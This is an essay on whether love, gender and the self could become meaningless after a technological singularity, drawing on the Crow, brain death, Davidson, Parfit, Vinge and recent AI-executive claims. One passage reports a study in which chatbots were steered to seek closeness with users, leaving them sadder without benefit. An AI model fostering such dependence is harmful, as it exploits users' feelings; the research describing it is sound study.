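When Harari writes that love will become irrelevant, he could mean that our successors will not love, will have no need to tell love apart from other attachments, will love without thinking it important, or will be unable to grasp what we meant by the word. We would understand a report that they love one another but don't think it important, however much it surprised us. Only a failure of understanding could make their world meaningless to us.

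Even then, we might still understand the successors. People understand dogs quite well, although a dog cannot grasp what a mortgage is. Likewise, if the successors could make no sense of "love" but we could follow everything they did, they would at most puzzle us. Harari's conclusion therefore depends on both the loss of our concepts and the successors living by concepts that we could not learn.

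### Counting coup after the buffalo

The closest historical case may be the Crow, a people of the western United States who lived by hunting buffalo. Under pressure from the US government, they moved to a reservation late in the nineteenth century. Their last great chief, Plenty Coups, told his friend Frank Linderman in the late 1920s that "when the buffalo went away the hearts of my people fell to the ground". He added, "After this nothing happened."

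In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear proposes a more literal reading of his words than the obvious one, that he was describing grief. The philosopher Charles Taylor explains Lear's reading in detail in *A Different Kind of Courage* (2007). A Crow warrior won honour by counting coup. One form of this was to plant a stick in front of the enemy and defend that spot to the death. The Crow followed the herds, so their territory had no fixed border, and planting the stick forced their rivals to recognise one.

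On the reservation, the government forbade war between tribes. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but there was no enemy to face and no border to mark, so "nothing can count as counting coups", as Lear puts it. Lear compares two people who want a buffalo burger. One goes to a restaurant and learns that the last buffalo is dead, so he can order a burger but not get it. The other lives in a future without restaurants, where nothing he does could count as ordering.

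The loss spread because so much of Crow life depended on war. Parents named girls as well as boys after a famous man's exploit, and people prayed mainly for success in battle. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Taylor contrasts the Crow's loss with that of a champion footballer whose sport suddenly disappears. The footballer would suffer badly but could still be a good parent or run a business, whereas a Crow father had lost the skills he was supposed to hand on.

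On Lear's reading, nothing happened because nothing people did could still count as an event in the life they knew. A reader today can still learn in a few minutes what counting coup was and why it mattered. In *Radikale Hoffnung*, the German edition, Lear (2023) explains that the Crow could still understand the old kind of courage and feel nostalgia for it, but could no longer use it to decide what to do. So no act could be an instance of counting coup any more, even though the Crow understood the concept and cared deeply about it.

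The evidence for this reading is thin. It rests on a remark Plenty Coups made as an old man, decades after the events, which somebody else wrote down. The Los Angeles Times' *Discoveries* (2006) quotes the sentence that came next, "There was little singing anywhere", which fits ordinary grief just as well. Lear calls the book a thought experiment about what Plenty Coups could have meant. It is still useful as a description of how a way of life might end, even if Plenty Coups meant something simpler.

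The Crow also found new things to do. Plenty Coups led them into farming, encouraged the young to go to university, and took tribal lawyers to Washington, where they successfully lobbied to keep large territories. Lear argues that this took a "thinner" concept of courage, which no longer required a battlefield and meant facing an uncertain future without illusions and acting anyway.

### A new test for death

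Doctors revised a more widely shared concept, death, in the 1960s. Until then, American courts treated people as alive while their hearts beat and they breathed. In 1957 a car crash killed Hugh Smith at once and left his wife Lucy unconscious until she died 17 days later. A petitioner asked the court to treat them as having died together, because both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The Arkansas Supreme Court refused in 1958, remarking that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

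The old test for death worked because the brain died within minutes of the heart and lungs stopping. Mechanical ventilators changed this by keeping a patient's lungs and heart going after the brain had stopped for good. In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors count a patient as dead if the brain had permanently stopped working. The committee wanted to relieve families and hospitals of a great burden and to avoid disputes over organs for transplant.

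To meet the criterion, a patient must not respond even to intense pain, must show no movement or reflexes, and must make no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirms the diagnosis. Doctors first rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs, and they repeat the tests at least a day later. The committee also told doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off while the patient was still legally alive.

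The question "Is this patient dead?" had come close to having no good answer. Legally, the patient was alive, but many doctors thought the patient had already died. Mathematicians can leave 1/0 undefined, but a hospital has to decide whether to keep treating a patient, so people adopted a new test for death and kept the concept.

Technology may not have changed the concept of death at all. *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023) asks whether technology alters distinctions such as dead and alive or only the way we apply them. One could argue that "dead" always meant that a life had ended for good, and that the committee only found a better way to tell when this had happened. The paper suggests looking for change across a whole network of related concepts instead of in one at a time.

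Some people still reject the new test. The Harvard ethicist Robert Truog told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that the committee's reasoning was "not entirely intuitive", and De Georgia reports in *History of brain death as death* that doctors accept brain death throughout the world, although many controversies remain unsettled. Each side knows what the other means, and a doctor from 1900 could follow the argument after an hour's explanation.

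### How people repair a strained concept

Philosophers of technology now study such cases under the name of conceptual disruption, a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise it. Hopster and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, describe three forms:

- In a gap, people have no concept that fits something new.
- In an overlap, conflicting concepts both seem to fit, as when a social robot strikes people as alive although they know it is not.
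- In a misalignment, a concept seems to fit, but using it goes against people's values. Some critics think this would happen if we gave robots the moral standing of animals.

The same technology can cause more than one of these. In *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*, Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026) explain that the ventilator first brought the concepts of "life" and "death" into conflict. Attempts to resolve the conflict then left a gap, which the concept of "brain death" filled.

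Hopster and Löhr argue that people who repair a disrupted concept mostly want it to keep serving its old function. Marchiori and Sta. Maria call a concept resilient if it can do this under pressure, whether by staying the same or by adapting. For example, lawyers needed a way to make somebody pay for damage even when nobody could prove carelessness, as with harm done by a pet. They added "strict liability" to the older concept of liability. The older concept then covered fewer cases but still served to assign responsibility. Concepts with little resilience can easily become obsolete.

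Marchiori and Sta. Maria also warn against treating a concept's survival as proof of its resilience. A building that has stood for a century in a place without earthquakes may or may not be able to withstand one. Similarly, many of our concepts have never been tested by a severe disruption, though the concept of death has.

This literature suggests that disrupted concepts are usually revised, but its cases may not be typical. To write about a concept's disruption, a philosopher has to explain what the concept meant before and what people think now, so a change that nobody could explain would never appear among the examples.

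The cases also mostly involve one or a few concepts, while the surrounding ones stay the same. The Harvard committee did not have to reconsider what a hospital, a family or a promise was. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that this may be changing. It describes a condition in which many basic inherited categories become open to doubt at once, even for people who never discuss philosophy. It argues that none of the pressures is new in kind, but that their combination is new. The paper proposes a way to think about the effects of AI and does not measure how many people are affected. If it is right, the Crow, who had to rebuild many concepts at the same time, may be a better guide to the coming decades than the case of the ventilator.

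### Davidson's argument against wholly alien concepts

Nobody has produced an example of a concept that is completely closed to us, and the philosopher Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), thought nobody could. A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts through which people sort and understand the world. Some historians and linguists had claimed that other cultures or periods had schemes we could not translate into ours. Davidson noticed that they explained these schemes in English. Thomas Kuhn, for example, wrote that scientists before and after a revolution live in different worlds, but described both worlds well in modern terms.

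Davidson's main argument concerns a scheme that we could not translate at all. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Beings with a wholly different scheme would speak a language of which we could translate no significant part.
2. To call it a language, we would need some test other than translation.
3. The usual proposal is that a language organises the world or fits the evidence.
4. To organise something is to arrange the things in it, so we would have to recognise the same things that the speakers arrange. We would then already have begun to translate.
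5. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true. The test therefore becomes whether their sentences are mostly true but untranslatable.
6. We do not understand what it is for sentences in a foreign language to be true apart from translating them.
7. So we can make no sense of a wholly untranslatable scheme.

The sixth step draws on the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German should imply, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence, and without a translation we could not state when that sentence is true.

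Davidson then turned to partial failure. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls look alike, but if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that he uses "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out only because you agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat there. Davidson thought all interpretation works like this. We have to assume that people are right about most things before we can find out where they differ from us.

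If Davidson is right, Harari faces a dilemma. If we could translate most of what the successors say, we could state which of our concepts they lack and explain many of theirs that are unfamiliar to us, so their world would not be meaningless to us. If we could translate nothing, we would have no grounds for saying they had concepts at all.

One reply is that partial failure is enough. Davidson agreed that we can be clear about local breakdowns, though he doubted that anyone could say for certain whether they come from different concepts or different beliefs. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to argue that schemes can differ even if every language is translatable. That would allow the successors to have a scheme without "love" or "me". But it supports only the weaker half of Harari's claim. A few of our concepts could fail while we still understood most of what happens,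 whereas Harari wrote that anything happening beyond the singularity is meaningless to us.

A stronger reply is that Davidson confuses what exists with what we could recognise. Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that a community of people who never developed mentally beyond the age of nine could not understand general relativity. The theory would still be true, and other people could understand it. Someone in that community who reasoned as Davidson does might conclude that no such theory made sense. Nagel asks why we should be any different.

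We would also have a reason to think the successors had a language even if we could not translate it, because their ancestors would have spoken ours. Davidson considered a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He answered that we would have only the Saturnians' word that they were translating Plutonian, and we might begin to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. This answer is less convincing for a series of generations, since each one would have learned to talk from its parents and we could watch the first few do so.

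Small changes can add up. Few English speakers can read *Beowulf* in the original, although every generation since then has understood its parents. But anyone can learn Old English in a year or two. Over many generations, a language might change so much that people can't understand it without studying it, but they could still learn it.

### The lion and the bat

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that translation might not be enough for understanding. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes how a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions may master the language and still not understand the people. Words get their meaning partly from the activities in which people use them, and lions share very few of those activities.

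He gives no argument that the gap could never be closed. People who work with lions can already tell when one is hungry, frightened or about to attack, and this would be easier if the lion could talk. Lions also eat, fight and raise their young, as we do. Harari's cyborg, which is never angry or sad, might have less in common with us than a lion does, even though it would know our language and have our libraries.

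In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Nagel argued that we may never be able to conceive of a bat's experience. Many bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes. Scientists can study a bat's ears and brain and predict where it will fly. We can also imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but that only tells us what it would be like for us to behave like a bat.

This matches Harari's remark that his cyborg would have emotions we cannot begin to imagine, but it does not support his conclusion. Nagel thought there was a fact about what a bat's experience is like, and that there might be facts no human language could express. He thought it would be a mistake to deny such facts because we cannot describe them, and pointed out that intelligent bats or Martians might make the same mistake and decide that there is nothing definite it is like to be us. So if the successors' feelings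 are like the bat's sonar, the question of how they feel has an answer that we cannot have, whereas the Big Bang comparison would require it to have no answer.

### Whom we could learn from

Davidson wrote that he would "neglect possible asymmetries", meaning cases in which translation works in only one direction. Time seems to produce such cases. Lear could learn about counting coup because Plenty Coups had lived in both worlds and was willing to talk, but nobody could go back to 1850 and tell a young Crow warrior what a tribal lawyer does in Washington.

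The young warrior had no teacher, but he could have understood one. Plenty Coups grew up among such warriors and later led delegations of lawyers. We too may be able to understand a teacher from 2200, unless people's minds by then are as far above ours as Vinge suspected.

We can also prepare some concepts ourselves. Hopster and colleagues consider what to call it when doctors take a baby out of an artificial womb after forty weeks. "Giving birth" does not quite fit, because a birth involves two living beings and this involves only one. They suggest that we may need a new word, and readers can see why without having met such a child.

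The Crow had less to guide them. Following custom, Plenty Coups had gone into the wilderness to seek a dream. In the dream he learned that the old life would end, and that the Crow would survive if they behaved like the chickadee, a small bird that listens and learns from others. He did not learn what the new life would be like. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, which is hope for something good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand. Taylor is less sure that people can sustain such a hope without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience.

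Even so, Plenty Coups could choose between ways of reaching the future without understanding it. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the US government. Plenty Coups allied with the government against the Sioux and other rivals because, he said, this was the only course that might let the Crow keep their country.

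## Whether love, gender and the self could become irrelevant

The concepts in Harari's list depend on different facts about human life, so no single technology would make them all irrelevant. A concept can become irrelevant in four ways, but only a failure of understanding would support his claim that our successors' world is meaningless to us.

### Men and women

The words "man" and "woman" are useful because one fact about a person predicts many others. Someone who can become pregnant is probably shorter than average and has a higher voice, and societies have expected different work and manners from the two groups.

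In *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone adapted Marx's account of class. She argued that men have power over women because women have to bear and raise children, just as owners have power over workers because they control the means of production. She concluded that equal rights would not be enough and that women had to take control of reproduction. Artificial wombs would free them from pregnancy by letting children grow outside anyone's body.

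Pinteric notes in *Ectogenesis as a Theme in The Dialectic of Sex* that ectogenesis did not exist when Firestone wrote the book. Firestone did not want to forbid pregnancy, and according to The New Statesman (2020) she expected it to become a "quaint, knowing throwback", like a white wedding dress. By 2020 scientists had kept premature lambs growing in "Biobags", which replace only the later part of a pregnancy.

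Firestone's goal was a world where "genital differences between human beings would no longer matter", which is close to Harari's word "irrelevant". In her world, bodies would still differ, but people would care about the difference as little as they now care about who is left-handed.

Many feminists distrusted the remedy because they suspected that reproductive technology would extend men's control over women's bodies. The ecofeminists of the 1980s, who celebrated women's part in reproduction, treated technology itself as a tool of male power. Firestone's diagnosis is also open to doubt, since in 1900 most countries denied the vote to women without children too. Firestone could answer that societies assign one role to all women because most of them bear children. But a role that extends to women who never have children might also outlast pregnancy itself, so artificial wombs alone might change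 little.

The historian of science Donna Haraway disagreed with the ecofeminists and wrote that she "would rather be a cyborg than a goddess". *A Manifesto for Cyborgs* (Haraway, 1985) describes the cyborg as "a creature in a post-gender world". Harari's cyborg has no sexuality either, but he uses it to show what we cannot imagine. Haraway used hers to describe people who already live so closely with machines that old boundaries have blurred. She wanted readers to enjoy that blurring and take responsibility for where they draw new boundaries.

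In *Postgenderism*, Dvorsky and Hughes (2008) turned the idea into a forecast. They think social reform can go only so far while bodies and brains remain gendered, and they know of no gender-free society, even among those that recognise a third gender. They expect artificial wombs, gene therapy and drugs that act on the brain to achieve what reform cannot. They want gendered traits to "become a matter of choice", but they do not want everyone to become alike.

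The ability to choose bodily traits could by itself put the words "man" and "woman" out of use. If people could choose separately between two options for each of ten traits, such as whether they can become pregnant, how deep their voice is and whether they grow a beard, there would be 1,024 combinations. If they chose at random, only about one person in 500 would have all the traits we now expect of a man or all those we expect of a woman, and a doctor or a tailor would learn very little from the words. But people copy one another, so a few combinations would probably become popular and acquire names, and two of them might be today's male and female ones.

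The idea has had a mixed reception. Women's Bioethics Blog (2008) polled its readers after an earlier draft and found that very few wanted to "overcome" gender, though many would embrace or transcend it. The writer Cannon (2011), in *Is postgenderism desirable?*, objects that the two sexes are not "accidental" because natural selection produced them. That is a fair correction, but it does not show that we should keep them, since natural selection also produced traits we can do without, such as wisdom teeth. The lawyer Martine Rothblatt proposed that the law stop recognising gender, which would need no new biology. *Posthuman Gender*, from IEET, the institute that published Dvorsky and Hughes, quotes Rothblatt's principle that "reason trumps biology".

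The end of the gender binary would not by itself be the end of gender. People who identify outside the two categories have added new ones. *Beyond Binary* groups these under the name "genderqueer" and argues that philosophers who study only men and women cannot explain these "new and quickly growing" identifications. A society with ten genders would have no binary, but it would use the concept of gender more than ours does. People who describe themselves as neither men nor women also need the concepts of man and woman to do so.

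Of the concepts on Harari's list, "men" and "women" seem the most likely to become irrelevant, through disuse or indifference, and this could happen without a singularity. But we would still understand a world without those categories. In Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969), people are neither male nor female for most of each month, then become one or the other for a few days, and readers have understood the story for more than fifty years.

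### Drugs that change love

Love depends on needing particular people and being able to lose them. Babies need years of care, adults want company and help, and anyone we love may leave or die. Hatred depends on other people being able to hurt us and on our remembering that they did.

The philosophers Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu argue in *Love Drugs* (2020) that love is biological as well as social, so changing brain chemistry can change love. Some medicines already do this by accident. Common antidepressants reduce many patients' sexual desire, and some patients find that they care less about their partners. Earp and Savulescu want researchers to study such effects and learn to use them. For example, a couple who hope to stay together for their children might take MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, during counselling, and a woman who cannot stop loving a violent man might take something to weaken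 the bond. They think people should take such drugs alongside therapy and never under pressure, because parents could, for instance, force them on a gay child.

Dvorsky and Hughes go further and imagine couples signing contracts to fix their desire on each other for an agreed period, while other people reduce their jealousy and attachment so that they can have several partners.

Suppose a husband takes a pill every morning that keeps him in love with his wife. She may worry that what he feels is only the effect of the pill. She could check by seeing what his feeling responds to. If he laughs at her jokes, worries when she is ill and would be distraught if another woman took her place, the pill has preserved something we would call love, which it has not done if he would dote on anyone. People could still apply this test after such drugs became common, so the drugs would not make the concept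 of love unusable.

Drugs that could sustain or end love would change more. People cannot choose their feelings, so a promise to love somebody for life has always been partly a prediction. With reliable drugs, a person could keep that promise by taking tablets, or break it on purpose. A widow could end her grief in an afternoon, and her friends might blame her for it. If everybody chose to feel no attachment, the word "love" would no longer describe anything people felt. But both they and we would understand what they were giving up.

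### Love for AI companions

An AI companion is always available and offers comfort without needing anything in return. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 31% called the chatbot a friend and 38% said they would feel a personal loss without it, but 59% would rather talk with friends or family and only 11% preferred the AI. According to the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married regularly chat with an AI that simulates a romantic partner.

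People in these relationships mostly use the old vocabulary. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examines a Reddit forum where members announce marriages to chatbots and show off their rings. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, thousands of users protested. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of their posts on X and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. "I am in full grief mode today," one user wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate in public, so the posts are evidence of how some devoted users talk but not of how common such feelings are.

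The word "love" has stretched to cover these cases, and *Measuring Love Toward AI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of how. The researchers started from a theory that divides love between people into six styles, and changed two of them after pilot studies. They removed passion and excitement from the passionate style, leaving only attraction to the AI's appearance. They redefined the practical style, which had concerned a partner's family and education, as the help that an AI can give. The resulting questionnaire gave consistent results among 899 adults in China, of whom 341 said they had been in a romance with an AI and the rest imagined one. The changes suggest which parts of the concept were hardest to apply to AI, but the consistent results do not show that people love chatbots, because the researchers had adjusted the definition of love to fit chatbots.

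There is also some evidence that love is becoming less important to a few people. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had started romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman said that her companion had taught her what it means to love someone, and that she could now accept a marriage without love because no man in her life came close to the companion. A man wished for a human partner who was "a little more obedient", and another said he had rarely asked his companion how she felt. If many people came to expect devotion without giving any, the word "love" might lose much of its current meaning.

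Reciprocity is the main thing missing from love with a chatbot. Some theorists hold that intimacy requires both sides to be vulnerable and to care for each other. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this view with the accounts of 30 people in love with chatbots. They concluded that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user already has, which would explain why the same technology comforts some people and harms others.

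The best controlled evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They ran trials with 3,534 British adults, adjusting a chatbot's internal signals so that it sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly. One group of 2,028 talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest talked to it once. People were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended if the chatbot sought a relationship than if it avoided one. Users wanted the companion more but liked it less. Their feeling of being understood declined over the month, fastest with the chatbots that sought closeness, and the four weeks had no discernible benefit for their mental or social well-being. The trial was short and the conversations were scheduled, so it is only a weak guide to a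 long romance.

On balance, these studies show the concept of love broadening more than losing relevance. If it were losing relevance, people would stop asking whether their partners really love them. The woman who said she could accept a loveless marriage had nearly left her companion because she wondered whether he liked her or only followed his design. Social media broadened the word "friend" in a similar way, and people still know which of their online friends they can rely on for help. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that users see their companions as "more than a tool" but also as "other-than-human", and recommends theories that do not treat human relationships as the standard. This could lead to a new word for these attachments, with "love" keeping its older meaning.

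I found no comparable evidence about hate. It could disappear if nobody could harm anyone else, or if people took drugs to remove it, though governments at war might prefer a drug that increased it. We could understand a world without hate, since many religions already promise one.

### Parfit's divided brain

Users who love a chatbot sometimes have to decide whether it is still the same companion after an update. One protester in Lai's collection, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The woman who doubted her companion's feelings also asked whether, after an update, he was still himself or "just another AI model that had inherited these memories". The provider can change a companion overnight without the user's consent. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) describes users who returned to a companion of months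 or years and found "a different person".

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the same question about people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagined a teletransporter. You enter a booth on Earth, and a scanner records the state of every cell in your body and destroys the body as it does so. A machine on Mars then builds an exact copy out of new matter. The person who steps out remembers entering the booth and has the cut you got while shaving that morning. Many people would say that you have travelled to Mars.

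Then engineers introduce a scanner that leaves the body intact. You stay on Earth and talk to your copy by video, but the scanner has damaged your heart, and you will die within days. Most people now feel that the person on Mars is somebody else, and take little comfort in knowing that he will love your family and finish your book. Yet he is exactly as he would have been if the first scanner had made him, and the only difference is what happened to the body on Earth.

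In Parfit's other case, your body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of your two identical siblings. Surgeons put one half of your brain into each sibling's body. If either half can support your whole mind, two people wake up, each with your memories and character. You might describe what has happened to you in three ways.

1. You have died. But if the surgeons had saved only one half, you would have survived, as some people do after losing half their brain. It is odd if a second success amounts to death.
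2. You are one of the two. But each has exactly the same claim, so nothing could make it the left one rather than the right.
3. You are both. But if you are the same person as the one on the left and also the same person as the one on the right, those two must be the same person as each other. They are in different beds, and one may die years before the other.

Parfit concluded that asking which of the two resulting people is you is an empty question. We could know everything about the operation and its results without finding an answer, because there is nothing more to know. Of everything on Harari's list, this comes closest to 1/x at x = 0, which is undefined. But only this question lacks an answer, and each of the two people can still say "my head hurts" and be right.

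Parfit also thought we should care less about identity than about whether somebody will have our memories, intentions and character, which can be true to varying degrees. Suppose you keep 90% of these links to your earlier self every ten years. After 70 years you would have 48% of them, and after 700 years less than 0.1%. By then you would still be connected to your earlier self by an unbroken chain, but have almost nothing in common with it.

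Philosophers who think a person is a living animal reject the teletransporter case because, on their view, the passenger dies. Parfit accepted his own conclusion and found it liberating. He wrote that he cared less about his own death and felt closer to other people. The self had become less important to him without any new technology, and he could easily explain the change to readers.

If machines could copy people, courts would have to decide who owes a mortgage when two people remember signing for it. They would probably need separate words for having the same body, having the same memories and being responsible for the same debts. The word "me" now covers all three because they reliably go together. The concept of the self would split into several concepts, and people would use them constantly.

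### Vinge on minds that merge

Harari says that "me" and "you" will become irrelevant but, apart from mentioning linking brains, gives little argument for it. Vinge had described a mechanism in the closing pages of his 1993 essay. He asked readers to imagine the best possible outcome, in which humans become their own successors and live for as long as they like. Even then, he argued, a mind that stays the same size cannot live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". It has to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with the person it used to be. This is the same process as Parfit's fading links.

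Vinge's main argument concerns bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between minds. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, and Vinge thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. If minds could exchange thoughts that fast, they could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

Some medical evidence supports the idea that bandwidth helps determine where one mind ends. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of about 200 million fibres between the halves of the brain. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga briefly showed such patients an object on the left and found that many could not name it but could pick it out with the left hand, somewhat as if two people were responding. Vinge claims that adding connections between people could make them behave like a single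 person.

Merging would also undermine our idea of good and evil, which he thought depends on separate minds. If ten minds merged after one of them had committed a murder, the new mind would remember both the killing and nine innocent lives. Punishing it would be unfair to the nine, but sparing it would let the murderer escape. Lying would also become strange, since nobody can deceive a mind that shares their thoughts.

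This is a better argument than Harari's because it identifies which fact a concept depends on and how technology would remove it. Bandwidth can also vary by degrees, so the self would blur gradually, without a singular moment. But the argument doesn't cover gender and barely covers love, and its conclusion is milder than Harari's. Vinge suggested that there might still be rules for telling self from other, based on the bandwidth of the connection. We also have some experience of merged agents, such as companies. When two companies merge, the new one normally takes over their debts and can be sued for what either did. This arrangement is intelligible and works well for money, although it works badly for guilt.

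Distance would also limit merging. In a mind as large as the Sun-powered one, signals would take so long to cross that some parts would know things other parts did not. For many purposes, the distinction between "me" and "you" would remain.

### What successors might still need

Successors who remained separate might need some of our concepts for practical reasons. Suppose two of them trade. If both deal honestly, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single trade, cheating always pays more. But suppose that after each trade there is a probability w of another, and that each will cheat for ever after against anyone who has cheated it. A trader who stays honest with an honest partner expects

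3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

while one who cheats from the start expects

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if w is ½ or more. The calculation does not depend on human biology, but each trader has to recognise the other when they next meet, expect it to keep dealing fairly and hold any past cheating against it. These abilities resemble identity, trust and a grudge, so something like hate might be useful even to machines that never felt angry.

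If a cheat could merge with a respected trader or send out a copy with a clean record, other traders would have more reason to keep track of who had done what. Successors that could copy themselves and merge might therefore care about identity more than we do, though they might track it with something like a digital signature instead of a face.

The argument supports trust better than it supports love. A bank can rely on a borrower's credit record without feeling any affection, and successors that could inspect one another's programs might not need the record. Raising offspring seems a stronger reason for love, because human children are helpless for years and need someone who will not abandon them for a more promising child. Successors made by copying adults, like Hanson's ems, would skip childhood. But successors that had to train new minds slowly and protect them in the meantime would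 also benefit from lasting attachment to those particular minds. Whether that attachment would feel like anything is a separate question, as with Nagel's bat.

None of this applies if a single mind ends up in control of everything, as Bostrom suspected might happen. That mind would have no partners to trust or rivals to resent, and it might have nobody to address as "you".

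## How futurists have used the word, from the 1980s to 2026

Some people hoped to become such successors themselves. In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in Los Angeles, started a magazine called *Extropy*, meaning the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Readers who called themselves Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. Hanson, Finney and Sandberg wrote on their mailing list.

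The Extropians never agreed about the singularity, and More himself expected only a surge, but some of them took the name Singularitarians. In 2000 Yudkowsky, who had joined their mailing list as a teenager, reserved that name for people working to bring about minds greater than human ones. Vinge had used "singularity" for an event that might happen to everybody, and now it was also a cause that people could join.

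The same year, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to soon write a program that could improve its own code. Within a few years he decided that such a program would probably be a catastrophe unless its makers first worked out how to give it good aims, and the Institute turned to that problem. From 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where Chalmers spoke in 2009 about the intelligence explosion.

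Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, at a NASA research park in California. It gave no degrees. Students on its summer course had to design a project that could help a billion people within ten years, and executives paid for short courses on how robotics or 3D printing might disrupt their industries. The short courses treated the singularity as rapid change that managers could prepare for, which is the growth sense at its weakest. Such preparation would be impossible if the singularity were an opaque wall, as Vinge described it.

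In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit. A month later the Singularity Institute, the group that believed most firmly in an intelligence explosion, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The university, which taught executives, kept "singularity" in its name.

### A singularity without a break

In the mid-2020s the heads of AI companies adopted the word. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that we were past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started", though so far it was much less weird than he thought it should be. He expected systems that find new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do physical work in 2027. He thought people would be amazed by each new ability, get used to it and ask for the next.

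Altman predicts the opposite of what Harari does, writing that in the 2030s people "will still love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes". Love comes first on his list of things that will stay, so he gives up the sense of "singularity" in which the concepts that give life meaning become irrelevant.

He also mostly drops the prediction sense of the word. He expects living through the change to feel "impressive but manageable", and he makes dated forecasts, one of which came true when AI found new mathematics in 2026. He does say that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but this is only Popper's point about future knowledge, which would hold without superintelligence.

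What remains of the concept is mostly growth. Altman writes that the exponential curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Like Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", this description fits every date on the curve, so it cannot show that 2025 was special.

One claim in his essay can be tested. He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better successors to themselves. He grants that this differs from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Researchers can measure how far this process has advanced, and some did so in 2026.

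### The announcements of 2026

According to LaPresse (2026), Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said on Diamandis's podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity." He compared it to an event horizon because it was a point of no return. But a change can be irreversible without being unpredictable or meaningless. For example, nobody could have undone the spread of farming after a few thousand years, and we understand quite well what followed.

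Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of January Musk called a social network for AI agents "just the very early stages of the singularity". He noted that people still use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. By that measure there is a long way to go, since the actual share is roughly one part in 20 trillion.

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, closed a Google conference in May by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that to him the word "means the era that we're in". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark, since foothills come before a mountain. At Stanford the next month, he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills, and that human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial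 Revolution, ten times faster (Stanford GSB, 2026). The second claim uses the growth sense of the singularity and gives figures that economists will be able to check.

On a podcast released on 25 July, Altman went further than he had in his essay. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) reports Russell's point that Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. So on Altman's own timetable, an intelligence explosion was still to come.

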